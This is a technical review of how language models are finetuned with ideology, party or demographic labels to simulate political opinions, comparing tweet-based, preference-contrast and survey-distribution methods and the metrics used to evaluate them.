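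Dhingra and colleagues studied a problem of the same form. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019, so a decade of news contains contradictory answers about which team he plays for. They call the effect on a model trained on that news "averaging", meaning that it has low confidence in every correct answer. They trained versions of T5, a Google language model, on news from 2010 to 2018. They compared a model trained without dates, a set of nine models trained on one year each, and a single model trained with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each text. They scored the models from 0 to 100 on filling in blanks in news articles and in a set of facts that change over time.

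| Training method | News articles, 2010–18 | Changing facts, 2010–18 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no years | 30.6 | 28.1 |
| Nine models, one per year | 33.4 | 28.5 |
| One model, year in the input | 32.1 | 29.6 |

With the year added, the pooled model recovered about half of what it had lost on news and beat the nine separate models on changing facts, with a ninth of their weights and training. On 2019–20, which none of the models had trained on, it scored best on both tests.

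Dhingra and colleagues suggest that a single model can learn patterns that a model trained on one year of text cannot, such as how often a fact changes. Similarly, a single political model could learn once what a court ruling says and learn from the labels how each side reacts. The differences are only a few points, though, and a newspaper's date is a far more reliable label than a Twitter user's ideology. Larger models also gained more from the year prefix, which fits the idea that a small model may make little use of a label.

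### Choosing the words of the label

He and colleagues used three terms per side to vary the instructions, with good reason. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) collected instructions for 75 tasks from 36 graduate students and found that tuned models consistently did worse with wordings absent from their training. In *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) raised accuracy by an average of 2.5% by training models to treat reworded instructions alike. By that standard, He and colleagues' instructions vary too little, because only the label changes. A user who asks "What would a liberal make of this?", for example, is using wording that never appeared in training.

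The synonyms are also uneven. The liberal set includes a party name, "Democratic", but the conservative set repeats "conservative" with a capital letter instead of including "Republican". This may be a mistake, but the term appears the same way in both the description and the template. If the training used the terms as printed, two thirds of the conservative examples used essentially the same word, and Llama's response to a request for a "Republican" perspective would depend on what it had learned about Republicans before the tuning.

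A less obvious drawback of using synonyms is that training pushes the model to treat leftists, liberals and Democrats as the same, even if the original Llama could distinguish them. This is because the choice among "liberal", "left" and "Democratic" is random, so the tweets paired with each term have the same distribution.

A model also has existing associations with an ordinary political word. In their 2024 project on Reddit forums, He and colleagues trained models without naming the forum, then added its name to the test prompt. This raised Llama's average score on the political forums by 2.8 points, but lowered its score for r/Anarcho_Capitalism from 76.7% to 66.7%. The researchers attributed the drop to a conflict between what the model learned in tuning and its earlier associations with the forum. The 2023 method should have less of this problem because the label is present during training,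 so tuning on the tweets can correct the model's earlier associations with it.

### Where to put the label, and how often

The 2023 recipe puts the label in the instruction, while the Swiss candidates project puts it in the system prompt. This choice can affect the model's output. *Position is Power* (2025) gave six commercial models the same information about demographic groups in one place or the other. The models consistently showed more bias in how they described people when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater in larger models.

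This doesn't settle which position in the prompt makes the model speak more accurately as a conservative. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports few consistent findings across studies of where and how to describe a persona in a prompt. It is safest to keep the instruction in the same position during and after training, as He and colleagues did by reusing their training instruction word for word. The system prompt suits a service whose operator sets the ideology for a whole conversation, while the user's message suits a researcher who changes the ideology with every request.

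Every example in the recipe has a label. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested labelling only half of their training examples. They generated artificial text from sets of grammar rules selected by up to five two-way choices, and put some or all of those choices before the text as labels. The model predicted text much better when it had the labels at test time, but without them its average loss was the same as that of a model that had never seen a label.

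That average hid a weakness on short prompts. Given five tokens and no label, the model trained without labels completed 81% of sequences grammatically. The model trained with all five labels completed none, apparently because it relied on labels to identify the grammar. The model trained with a single two-way label, the closest match to liberal versus conservative, completed 80%. Given 25 tokens, it did better than the model trained without labels, 88% to 82%.

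The recipe of He and colleagues differs in that every training example has a label. An easy precaution would be to include some unlabelled examples, or to remove the labels for the last part of training, so that the model also works without them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) takes the second approach, with web addresses as the labels.

### How much text from each side

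Having equal amounts of text from each side matters less for a labelled model, because the target for each label depends only on that side's tweets. Doubling the number of liberal tweets wouldn't change the 80% and 10% in the example.

Balance still matters when training is imperfect. The model gets less practice at speaking for the side with less text, and if it partly ignores the label, its answers for both sides drift towards the side that wrote more. Haller and colleagues aimed for 20,000 question-and-answer pairs per group in OpinionGPT. They came close for politics, with 20,000 from liberals and 18,000 from conservatives, but found only 11,000 from Germans. When groups are this uneven, showing the smaller group's examples more often seems better than deleting real text from the larger group, as Jiang and colleagues did with millions of tweets.

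### Chat model or base model

Llama-2-7b-chat could already follow an instruction such as "Generate a liberal perspective" before He and colleagues trained it. This helps when there are only a few hundred examples, but they trained on nine and a half million, which would have given a base model plenty of opportunity to learn one fixed instruction.

The case for using a base model is that chat training changes how a model writes. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They trained a classifier to pick out the machine's replies. Base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were the hardest to detect, though even with the best settings the classifier was usually right 75–85% of the time. Finetuning helped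 the instruction-tuned models most, but it made some base models easier to detect.

As the replies became harder to tell from human writing, they also became less similar in meaning to what the user had actually written. On Reddit, the typical similarity score fell from 0.25 to 0.20. This makes the replies less useful to a researcher who wants to know how conservatives will react to a ruling, because for that purpose the right opinion matters more than sounding human.

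A better reason to prefer a base model is that its responses may vary more. The method treats 1,000 responses as a sample of a side's opinions, so a model that gives the typical answer every time would turn 80% approval into 100%. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) used three base models and one instruction-tuned model for this reason, though it describes the evidence that instruction tuning reduces variety as limited. After finetuning on social media posts, the models mostly scored better on a benchmark of simulated human opinion. Minitaur, which was already built to imitate human behaviour, scored the same or slightly worse.

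### Real posts or answers written by a model

He and colleagues used the tweets as they were, so the model learns from what people on each side chose to write, including their insults and jokes. The tweets cover all sorts of subjects, and each takes its label from the account that posted it. A conservative's complaint about a delayed flight therefore goes into training as a "conservative perspective".

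By 2024, He and colleagues had switched to short answers from GPT-4o, which are cleaner than raw posts, but the views attributed to each side then come from another model. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) found that language models simulating political users exaggerate those users' most noticeable traits, more for some sides than others, and that this can lead to abusive language.

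Researchers can tidy the instruction without changing the answer. *When Detection Fails* (2025) had GPT-4o name the topic of each tweet, then trained on each topic paired with the original human tweet. Haller and colleagues used the titles of Reddit posts as instructions and the most upvoted replies as responses, so people had written both. Both methods look better suited to political instruction tuning than the 2023 recipe. However, upvotes favour opinions that are popular on the forum, which makes the model's answers more uniform than the group's views.

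### Weak points in the recipe

Only 9.2% of the nine and a half million tweets contained a recognised name, so more than nine in ten training instructions had no entity slot. Yet He and colleagues always filled the slot when they tested the model. The shortage is less serious than it sounds, because about 876,000 training examples still included a name.

The subjects that filled the slot are a bigger problem. Jiang and colleagues counted about 339,000 tweets containing "Trump" in the same data, so that one name could account for more than a third of the examples with a slot. The tests asked about "COVID-19 lockdowns" and "school closures during COVID-19", which are issues, and a recogniser built to find names would rarely pick them out. The tweets also end on 10 April 2020, months before a COVID-19 vaccine was available. The model therefore has to apply what it learned from phrases like "a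 conservative perspective towards Obama" to a kind of subject that rarely or never filled the slot in training. It may manage this because of what Llama had already learned before the instruction tuning.

A tweet can also mention something without expressing a view on it. If "China" is randomly chosen from the tweet "Trump should stand up to China", the tweet is treated as a perspective towards China, even though it is at least half about Trump. Having a model extract the topic of every tweet, as in *When Detection Fails*, would fill the empty slots and avoid some of these mismatches.

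Jiang and colleagues guessed each user's party from the politicians the user followed, and He and colleagues turned these guesses into the labels "liberal" and "conservative". Wrong labels pull the model towards the average. If one in ten accounts on each side were mislabeled, the targets in the earlier example would be 73% and 17% instead of 80% and 10%, and the partisan gap would shrink from 70 points to 56. Neither team estimated how many labels are wrong.

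Even when a person's party label is correct, it can misrepresent their ideology. *MPCG* (2025), which uses language models to rewrite claims for different political audiences, describes several kinds of Democrat. One is an older voter who is economically liberal and socially moderate, supports a stronger military and opposes more immigration. Another is a younger voter who wants to shrink the military and thinks billionaires are bad for society. The 2023 recipe would label both voters "liberal".

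The two labels also don't cover moderates or libertarians. A libertarian may side with conservatives on taxes and with liberals on drugs, so blending the two voices won't produce one. A moderate isn't an even mixture of partisan tweets either. The user can still type "Generate a libertarian perspective", but no tweet in the training set had that label, and the rule for selecting accounts excluded anyone who followed politicians from both parties. Llama would have to draw on its earlier training and would answer in the style of a partisan tweet.

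### The reasons for preferring one model

Under this recipe, training two models would take about as much total time as training one, which doesn't support He and colleagues' claim that two models would double the resources. Training time depends mainly on how many examples a model goes through, and each of the two models would go through half of them, so there would be two runs of about 45 hours instead of one of 90. A single model is still more convenient because it needs only one run to set up and one set of weights to maintain, which matters more as the number of groups grows.

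The claim of versatility has better support. Changing one word in the instruction switches the model to another ideology, without the need to load a different one. But this works only for ideologies in the training data. To add libertarians, the researchers would have to train the shared model further and risk altering how it speaks for the other groups, whereas with separate models they could leave the existing ones alone. Labels may reduce that risk. When Dhingra and colleagues updated their year-labelled model with newer articles, it did about as well as one retrained from scratch, in a thirtieth of the steps and without losing knowledge of earlier years. He and colleagues did not test adding a group to their model.

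They also argue that a single model can better handle political views that are "nuanced and context-dependent", and that separate models may perpetuate "siloed conversations". Nothing in the training method is designed to achieve this. It uses two labels, treats different political terms as synonyms and pairs each instruction with one tweet from one side, so no training example shows a liberal and a conservative answering the same question. Training on both sides could still improve how the model handles an issue, as training on text from many years seems to have helped with facts that change. Testing this would require a comparison with two separate Llama models trained on the same tweets, which He and colleagues did not train.

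## Other labels and training targets: parties and survey groups

The Swiss smartvote data covers more than two sides, and its candidates all comment on the same questions, so it avoids two limits of the 2023 method. Stammbach and colleagues tuned a single Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on the 100,000 comments. The model distinguished the parties best when training also contrasted them with each other.

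In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained a model on survey results instead of written opinions. The model learns to predict what share of a group, such as Republicans or Hindus, picks each answer to a question.

### Contrasting parties on the same question

The Swiss comments cover about 200 questions from the elections of 2015, 2019 and 2023. Three quarters are in German, most of the rest are in French and about 2% are in Italian. The system prompt names the party, and the user's message contains the question. Stammbach and colleagues kept 14 questions out of training, all of them new in 2023, to test whether the model can infer a party's position on an issue it wasn't trained on.

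The preferred answer in each training example is a real comment by a candidate from the party named in the prompt. The rejected answer is a real comment on the same question, in the same language, by a candidate from another party. Nobody judged one comment to be better than the other. A Social Democrat's comment counts as rejected when the prompt names the right-wing SVP, but it can be the preferred answer when the prompt names the Social Democrats.

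The training objective is odds ratio preference optimization, which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in *ORPO* (2024). For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\Phi(y^+\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\Phi(y^-\mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}_\Phi(y\mid x)=\frac{P_\Phi(y\mid x)}{1-P_\Phi(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, including the party, $y^+$ is the preferred comment and $y^-$ is the rejected one. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred comment, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the contrast. $P_\Phi$ is averaged over tokens on a log scale, so length alone doesn't make a comment count as improbable.

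If the model gives both comments the same probability, the odds ratio is 1 and the contrast adds $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69, to the loss before weighting. If the preferred comment has a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.2, their odds are 1 and 0.25, the ratio is 4 and the contrast adds only 0.22. Each pair has less influence as its ratio grows, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong.

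The supervised term alone doesn't directly penalise any particular wrong answer. When Hong and colleagues tuned a small model only on the preferred answers in a set of dialogues, the rejected answers also became more probable, by a similar amount. The same could easily happen with the Swiss comments. Candidates from rival parties who answer the same question in German use much of the same vocabulary and write comments of similar length and tone. Training on one comment therefore makes the model better at writing smartvote comments in general, including those of the wrong party.

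As with the tweets, the label affects so little of the wording that a model can mostly ignore it, though in theory the label should be enough on its own. The contrast term gives the party more weight, because the two comments answer the same question in the same language and differ mainly in who wrote them.

It could also exaggerate the difference. In the earlier example, 80% of one side and 10% of the other approve of a policy. If training draws pairs at random for the first side, the preferred comment approves and the rejected one disapproves in 72% of them, the reverse is true in 2%, and the two comments agree in the other 26%. Among the pairs that disagree, approval is therefore preferred by 36 to one, although the side itself is split only four to one. The supervised term pulls the model back towards the real split, and the outcome depends on $\lambda$. Hong and colleagues used values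 from 0.1 to 0.25 for their larger models.

They also found that models tuned this way gave more uniform answers to a repeated prompt than models tuned with DPO, the method *PoliTune* used. The difference was clear for one model and slight for the other. The uniformity matters to a researcher who wants the range of opinion within the party, but little to a voter who wants to know the party line.

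### How much the contrast helped

Stammbach and colleagues compared the models' comments with real ones using MAUVE, an automated score that is higher when two collections of texts are more alike. These scores cover all 14 held-out questions, and every model was told which party to speak for.

| Model | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, prompt only | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, prompt only | 0.24 |
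| Llama 3, supervised tuning | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, few-shot prompt | 0.49 |
| Llama 3, tuned with ORPO | 0.64 |

Ordinary tuning with labels did no better on Llama 3 than a few examples in a prompt did on ChatGPT. This is discouraging for the 2023 recipe, which works the same way, but Llama 3 started from 0.08 and ChatGPT from 0.24, so tuning gained slightly more than the examples did. The researchers don't report few-shot results for Llama 3, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

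The gap between 0.38 and 0.64 is better evidence, because both results come from the same Llama 3 trained on the same collection of comments. The contrast is the obvious explanation, but the researchers also took each method's training settings from a different earlier paper and didn't tune either set. They tried DPO and RLHF too, but the results looked too poor to evaluate further. DPO also contrasts preferred and rejected answers, so contrast evidently doesn't guarantee good results.

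Here too, MAUVE can fail to detect comments assigned to the wrong party, because the scores cover all the parties together. A model that swapped the Greens' comments with the SVP's could still produce a realistic collection.

A more direct measure is the word overlap between the parties' answers, which is the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It averaged 0.24 for the ORPO model, about half the figure for ChatGPT 3.5 with only a prompt. Few-shot prompting and supervised tuning each cut ChatGPT's overlap by about 30%. When asked whether the state should do more for equal opportunities in education, ChatGPT gave the same answer in favour for the Social Democrats and the SVP. The ORPO model answered for the SVP that promoting low-achieving pupils is not the solution. Less overlap isn't always better. The figure to aim for is the overlap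 between real comments from different parties, which the researchers don't give.

To check whether the answers fit the right party, an annotator with a degree in political science compared pairs of them, with real comments for reference, and preferred the ORPO model's in about 60% of cases. Among the 68 comparisons without a tie, the ORPO model won 60% of the 35 decided on accuracy, 44% of the 27 decided on nuance and half of the other six. Its total was therefore about 36 wins, or 53%. The overall 60% figure may count ties differently, but either way the preference is much weaker than one would expect from the MAUVE scores.

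All the chatbots in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more accurate about the parties. Atkinson (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, had an untuned Gemini 3 Flash recommend a party to each of 6,022 Germans based on their policy views. For most of them, following the advice would have improved the match between their views and their party's. But Gemini recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW. Matching voters to parties is a different task from writing as a party, but the result suggests that even a newer untuned model can handle some parties much worse than others.

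### Eleven labels with unequal amounts of text

Koniaris and colleagues extended the single labelled model to eleven affiliations in the UK Parliament, including three that aren't parties (the bishops, the independent "crossbench" peers and the non-affiliated members). They tuned five models on 447,778 speeches, with the affiliation, political orientation, topic, debate section and chamber in every prompt. They used ordinary supervised tuning with QLoRA and did not train the models on contrasts between parties.

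To score a generated speech, the researchers converted it into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared it with the average for the party's real speeches. After tuning, four of the five models came closer to the intended party, with gains ranging from negligible to very large. All five improved on a similar score for left–right position. However, a speech can move closer to Labour's average just by sounding more like a parliamentary speech, which would also move it closer to the Conservatives' average. A comparison with the nearest rival party would be more informative. The researchers did not have people check the results.

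The Conservatives supplied 58.9% of the speeches and Labour 24.3%, and the scores for these two parties were stable across models. Scores for smaller groups varied more, but size was not the only factor. Qwen did especially well on the bishops, scoring 0.664 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Mistral scored only 0.436 on the non-affiliated members. A model can learn from a label only what the people under it have in common, which is a good deal for bishops but little beyond having no party for non-affiliated members.

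*Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a separate model for each of five political positions instead of combining them in one. It first trains a left, a centre and a right model, then refines the left and right ones into two versions each. Related positions share their early training, which saves some work, but getting a different position still requires switching models.

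### Learning percentages instead of opinions

A model that always gives a party's typical answer leaves out the disagreement within the party. Suh and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how answers split.

The SubPOP training data comes from the American Trends Panel, a long-running series of surveys by the Pew Research Center. It contains 3,229 questions with the answers of 22 groups, defined by region, education, gender, race, income, religion, party and ideology, which makes about 70,000 pairs of a group and a question. The prompt first identifies the group with a short survey item, such as a question about party affiliation followed by the answer "Republican". It then gives the question whose answers the model has to predict, with the options lettered A, B, C and so on.

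The researchers read off the probability the model gives each letter as the next token and use these probabilities as the predicted percentages, so the model doesn't need to generate any text. Jiang and colleagues needed a thousand generated tweets and a sentiment program to estimate a party's view.

The loss is the average KL divergence between the real percentages and the predicted ones:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Phi)=\mathbb{E}_{q,g}\left[\sum_{a} p_H(a\mid q,g)\,\log\frac{p_H(a\mid q,g)}{P_\Phi(a\mid q,g)}\right]$$

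Here $q$ is the question, $g$ is the group, $a$ is an answer option, and $p_H$ is the share of people in the group who chose it. Apart from a constant that training can't change, this is the loss of the single labelled model, with the group as the label and one letter as the response. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to an option that many people chose, so training pushes the model to give some probability to the answers of a sizeable minority.

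Training the model on individual answers in the right proportions should therefore give the same result as training it on the percentages, and it nearly did. Suh and colleagues tested this by replacing each set of percentages with 50 or 100 separate examples. They also trained a version on only the most popular answer for each group. With Llama-2-7B, the error was 0.110 for 50 examples, 0.107 for 100, 0.106 for the percentages themselves and 0.163 for the most popular answer alone. The best prompt without any training had an error of 0.173 on the same test, so most of the benefit of training came from learning the spread of answers within each group.

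### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

These errors are Wasserstein distances. The idea is to treat the predicted percentages as piles of earth and ask how much earth has to move, and how far, to turn them into the real ones. For a question with $n$ ordered options,

$$W=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\left|F_H(i)-F_\Phi(i)\right|$$

where $F_H(i)$ is the share of real respondents who chose option $i$ or an earlier one, and $F_\Phi(i)$ is the model's prediction of that share. Suppose 40% of a group strongly agree, 30% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree, and the model predicts 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. It has put 10% of the group at the wrong end of the scale, three steps away. The three differences are 0.1 each, so the distance is 0.3 divided by 3, or 0.1.

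KL divergence ignores the order of the options. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it treats confusing "strongly agree" with "agree" the same as confusing "strongly agree" with "strongly disagree". Suh and colleagues also tried training directly on the Wasserstein distance, but this matched real answers only about as well as training on KL divergence. They kept KL divergence because it also works for options with no natural order.

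They tested the tuned model on OpinionQA, a set of about 500 questions from other waves of the Pew panel, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. They compared it with several prompts and with *Modular Pluralism* (2024), a system that combines separate models of different communities. The table shows the average distance over all 22 groups. Every model in the table except *Modular Pluralism* is Llama-2-7B.

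| Method | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt, no training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Few-shot prompt | 0.186 | 0.217 |
| Ensemble of community models | 0.285 | 0.279 |
| One model tuned on survey percentages | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Human sampling floor | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row, the sampling floor, is the distance between the survey's respondents and random resamples of the same respondents. No method can be expected to do much better. On a four-option question, the tuned model's distance of 0.106 is equivalent to placing 32% of the group one option away from their actual answers, compared with 52% for the best prompt and 9% for the sampling floor. Tuning closed a little under half of the gap between the best prompt and the floor.

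The untuned Llama was barely better than a blind guess, so it was easy to improve on. Llama-3-70B, with ten times as many weights, reached 0.138 with a prompt and 0.094 after tuning, so the tuned small model did better than the untuned large one. More data would probably help, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of the data gave about three quarters of the improvement, and the researchers estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to get down to 0.07.

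### Parties, ideologies and groups left out of training

Suh and colleagues also report results for groups whose answers were not in the training data. These are the distances on OpinionQA for the political groups, again with Llama-2-7B.

| Group | In training? | Prompt only | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Yes | 0.172 | 0.099 |
| Republican | Yes | 0.196 | 0.105 |
| Independent | No | 0.155 | 0.093 |
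| Liberal | Yes | 0.192 | 0.100 |
| Moderate | Yes | 0.151 | 0.094 |
| Conservative | Yes | 0.169 | 0.103 |
| Very liberal | No | 0.202 | 0.111 |
| Very conservative | No | 0.208 | 0.107 |

The untuned model was worse at predicting Republicans than Democrats, and tuning almost removed the difference. Tuning helped the three groups outside the training data about as much as the groups in it, closing an average of 43% of the gap to the sampling floor, compared with 47%.

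A model could achieve much of this without using the label, by learning how Americans in general answer surveys. To check, the researchers prompted the model with one group and compared its answers with another group's. If the model uses the label, its predictions for Democrats should match Democrats' answers better than Republicans', and the mismatch with Republicans should grow with the real disagreement between the two groups. The tuned model reproduced the pattern of real disagreement for party, ideology, age and education, but the untuned Llama did not.

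Some of these "unseen" groups, however, closely resemble groups in the training data. The model had trained on liberals, moderates and conservatives, so answering as "very conservative" required only a small extrapolation. The gains were smallest for groups without similar groups in the training data. Tuning closed only 28% of the gap for people whose race was recorded as "other" and 30% for Orthodox Christians. The results are encouraging for a researcher who wants to add a political position between or just beyond existing labels. They are weaker evidence that the method would work for libertarians, who don't fit on the line from liberal to conservative.

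Later projects condition the model on more than one trait. *AlignSurvey* (2025) gives the model a respondent's demographic profile, and tuning roughly halved the Wasserstein distance. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) also aims to predict the answers of people with a particular combination of background traits. Its model can train further on a small sample of real answers to a new question. Combining traits would let a researcher ask about young Republicans instead of all Republicans, which Suh and colleagues had left as an open question.

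### Why the ensemble's score doesn't settle one model against many

The single model's large advantage, 0.106 against 0.285, may not come from using one model instead of several separate ones, because the two systems also differ in almost everything else.

*Modular Pluralism* uses six copies of Mistral-7B, each tuned on either news or social media from the left, centre or right. When a user asks for a particular group's view, each copy writes a comment. A larger model picks the comment that best reflects the group and uses it to write the answer. Adding a community doesn't require retraining the larger model, so the method works even with a commercial model whose weights are secret.

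None of the six copies learned from survey answers, and none represents Hindus or people in the Northeast, two of the groups in the OpinionQA test. Suh and colleagues trained their model on the tested groups' answers to similar questions from the same polling organisation. Any method with that data would have had a large advantage on the test.

The form of the answer matters at least as much. The ensemble's original test on OpinionQA measured only how often the model's most probable answer was also the group's most popular one. The ensemble did help by that standard. In Suh and colleagues' version, which used GPT-3.5 as the larger model, the error rate fell from 72.7% with a plain prompt to 55.6%. But a model that is good at picking the most popular answer can still be very bad at estimating percentages. If a group splits 55 to 45 on a two-option question, a model that assigns 100% to the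 majority answer has a distance of 0.45, while an uninformed guess of 50–50 has a distance of 0.05.

Chat models tend to put most of their probability on one answer. The untuned chat version of Llama-2-7B did this on OpinionQA, often favouring the letter "A", and scored 0.308 as a result. Tuning on the survey percentages lowered its score to 0.109, nearly level with the tuned base model. The ensemble's 0.285 is close to the untuned chat model's score, and probably reflects the larger model that gives the final answer more than the six smaller models that supply comments. *Modular Pluralism* has a separate procedure for predicting percentages, which averages the answers obtained from all six comments, but Suh and colleagues tested the procedure that picks a single comment.

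The same model can give different results depending on how its answers are obtained. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared several ways of obtaining multiple-choice answers from language models and found that how closely the answers matched those of individual human respondents varied strongly by method. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) asks models to write out a group's percentages instead of reading them from the next-token probabilities. It averages several answers from base models, whose answers are unstable, and takes a single answer from the stable chat-style models.

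Suh and colleagues compared their single labelled model only with prompts and the ensemble. A clean test would compare it with 22 adapters, one for each group, trained on the same survey data and the same Llama model.

Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, built a different kind of ensemble. They created a pool of simulated respondents by giving an untuned model many different character descriptions, then used regression to find the weighted mix that best matched a group's real answers. Republicans and Democrats are different mixes of the same pool, so no prompt has to name either party. With respondents simulated by GPT-4o, the best version scored 0.1069 on 208 held-out questions from OpinionQA, compared with 0.1066 for the tuned SubPOP model.

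To reach that tie, Wang and colleagues fitted the weights to each group's answers to other questions in the same survey, which the SubPOP model never saw. They also tried eight configurations, and their default ones did clearly worse, scoring 0.121 and 0.123. But the method needed no finetuning, and it matched the SubPOP model once it had real percentages to fit, which the community models never had.

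## Testing whether the model represents each side accurately

Suh and colleagues could score their model against published survey percentages. No similar figures exist for a model that writes tweets, because no pollster records what share of conservative tweets about mask mandates are angry. In 2023, He and colleagues therefore built their own reference figures. They divided real tweets on contested issues into liberal and conservative, then used classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to detect the stance, emotions and moral themes in each tweet. They ran the same classifiers on tweets from the tuned Llama and compared the results.

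There are three classes of stance and eleven emotions, including joy, anger and fear. The ten moral classes are five values, such as care and loyalty, and their opposites, such as harm and betrayal.

### Two measures and what they miss

One measure is the KL divergence between the model's tweets and the real ones, which He and colleagues calculate separately for each side:

$$D_s=\sum_k Q_s(k)\log\frac{Q_s(k)}{P_s(k)}$$

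Here $Q_s(k)$ is the share of the model's tweets for side $s$ that fall into class $k$, and $P_s(k)$ is the share of that side's real tweets that do. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a slightly different number.

The other measure, class tendency accuracy, depends only on direction. If real liberals express more fear about an issue than real conservatives do, the model scores a point when its liberal tweets also express more fear than its conservative ones. The accuracy is the fraction of classes where the model gets the direction right, so guessing would score about 50%.

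A model can do well on both measures and still badly misrepresent each side's politics. Suppose 70% of one side's real tweets and 30% of the other side's support a policy, and the rest oppose it. The table compares three imaginary models.

| | Support, side A | Support, side B | Divergence, A | Divergence, B | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tweets | 70% | 30% | – | – | 40 points |
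| Model that flattens the sides | 55% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 5 points |
| Model that ignores the label | 50% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 points |
| Model that exaggerates | 90% | 10% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 80 points |

The flattening model gets the direction of the disagreement right and keeps both divergences under 0.1, but it removes seven eighths of the disagreement. A model that ignores the label has almost the same divergence. The exaggerating model also gets the direction right but doubles the gap.

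The simplest remedy is to report the gap itself, as a ratio:

$$G=\frac{Q_A-Q_B}{P_A-P_B}$$

where each term is now the share of tweets in support. An accurate model has a ratio of 1. The flattening model has 0.125 and the exaggerating model has 2. He and colleagues plot the class shares in their appendix, but none of their tables gives the size of the gap.

### What tuning changed

He and colleagues tested sixteen issues. Five concern COVID-19 (the virus's origin, lockdowns, masks, schools and vaccines) and five concern abortion (religion, bodily autonomy, the fetus, women's health and exceptions). The other six come from tweets by members of Congress and cover abortion, the Affordable Care Act, guns, immigration, LGBTQ issues and the Islamic State group. They compared the tuned model's 1,000 tweets per issue and side only with those of the untuned Llama-2-7b-chat.

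The counts and averages below come from the paper's printed figures, excluding one emotion row that looks like a copying error. Each issue counts twice, once for each side.

| Measure | Tuning lowered divergence in | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance, COVID-19 | 9 of 10 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Stance, abortion | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Stance, Congress | 4 of 12 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
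| Emotion, abortion and Congress | 19 of 20 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| Moral themes, COVID-19 and Congress | 22 of 22 | 1.23 | 0.52 |

Tuning brought the emotions and moral themes in the model's output much closer to those of real tweets. It also brought stances on COVID-19 closer, but elsewhere the untuned model was usually closer to the real stances. Across all 32 stance comparisons, tuning raised the average divergence from 0.24 to 0.29.

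On abortion, tuning worsened the average almost entirely on the conservative side, where it rose from 0.16 to 0.39. The liberal average rose from 0.23 to 0.25. He and colleagues nevertheless write that the tuned model captured the clear partisan divide on abortion. Accuracy on abortion didn't improve either, since the model had the direction right for 13 of 15 stance classes both before and after tuning. In the Congress tweets, accuracy fell from 15 of 18 to 13 of 18.

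Results may have been better on COVID-19 because the training tweets run into the first weeks of the pandemic. Members of Congress also write differently from the ordinary users in the training data, so a model could learn those users' views well and still match politicians' tweets poorly.

### Figures in the wrong tables

The stance accuracy figures for the five COVID-19 issues can't be right. With three stance classes, an issue can only score 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, but these issues score 0.50 or 0.60 before tuning and 0.80 or 0.90 after it. Four of the five rows are identical to the same issues' rows in the moral themes table, where ten classes make such scores possible. They probably ended up in the wrong table.

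The emotion table has the same problem. Its accuracy rows for guns, immigration, LGBTQ issues and the Islamic State match the moral table exactly, and scores in tenths are impossible with eleven emotions. Its accuracy row for bodily autonomy matches the stance table. The emotion table's four divergence figures for the Islamic State are the same as the stance table's four for LGBTQ issues. The averages above leave out that Islamic State row.

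These look like copying errors, and no corrected version seems to exist. The bibliographic record for He and colleagues still lists only the November 2023 preprint. The errors matter because the jump on COVID-19 is the paper's most impressive result for stance accuracy, and the paper gives no usable figures for it. The finding of lower stance divergence on COVID-19 is still valid.

### Partisan, or only more like Twitter?

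Llama-2-chat writes more politely than people do on Twitter, so training it on any large set of tweets should make the emotions and moral language in its output more like Twitter's for both sides. Divergence would then fall even if the model learned nothing about how liberals and conservatives differ.

The emotion results look similar. On the six issues whose emotion figures seem sound in both tables, the average divergence fell from 1.56 to 0.44. With eleven emotions per issue, there were 66 directions to get right, and the model got 42 right before tuning and 42 after.

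On moral themes, by contrast, the untuned model got the direction right in 60 of 110 cases (eleven issues with ten classes each), barely better than guessing, while the tuned model got 81 right. A general shift towards Twitter's tone wouldn't produce that improvement, so the tuned model probably reflects some of the differences in how the two sides moralise. This is the paper's best evidence that the labels work, although it comes from one training run and the ten classes within an issue aren't independent.

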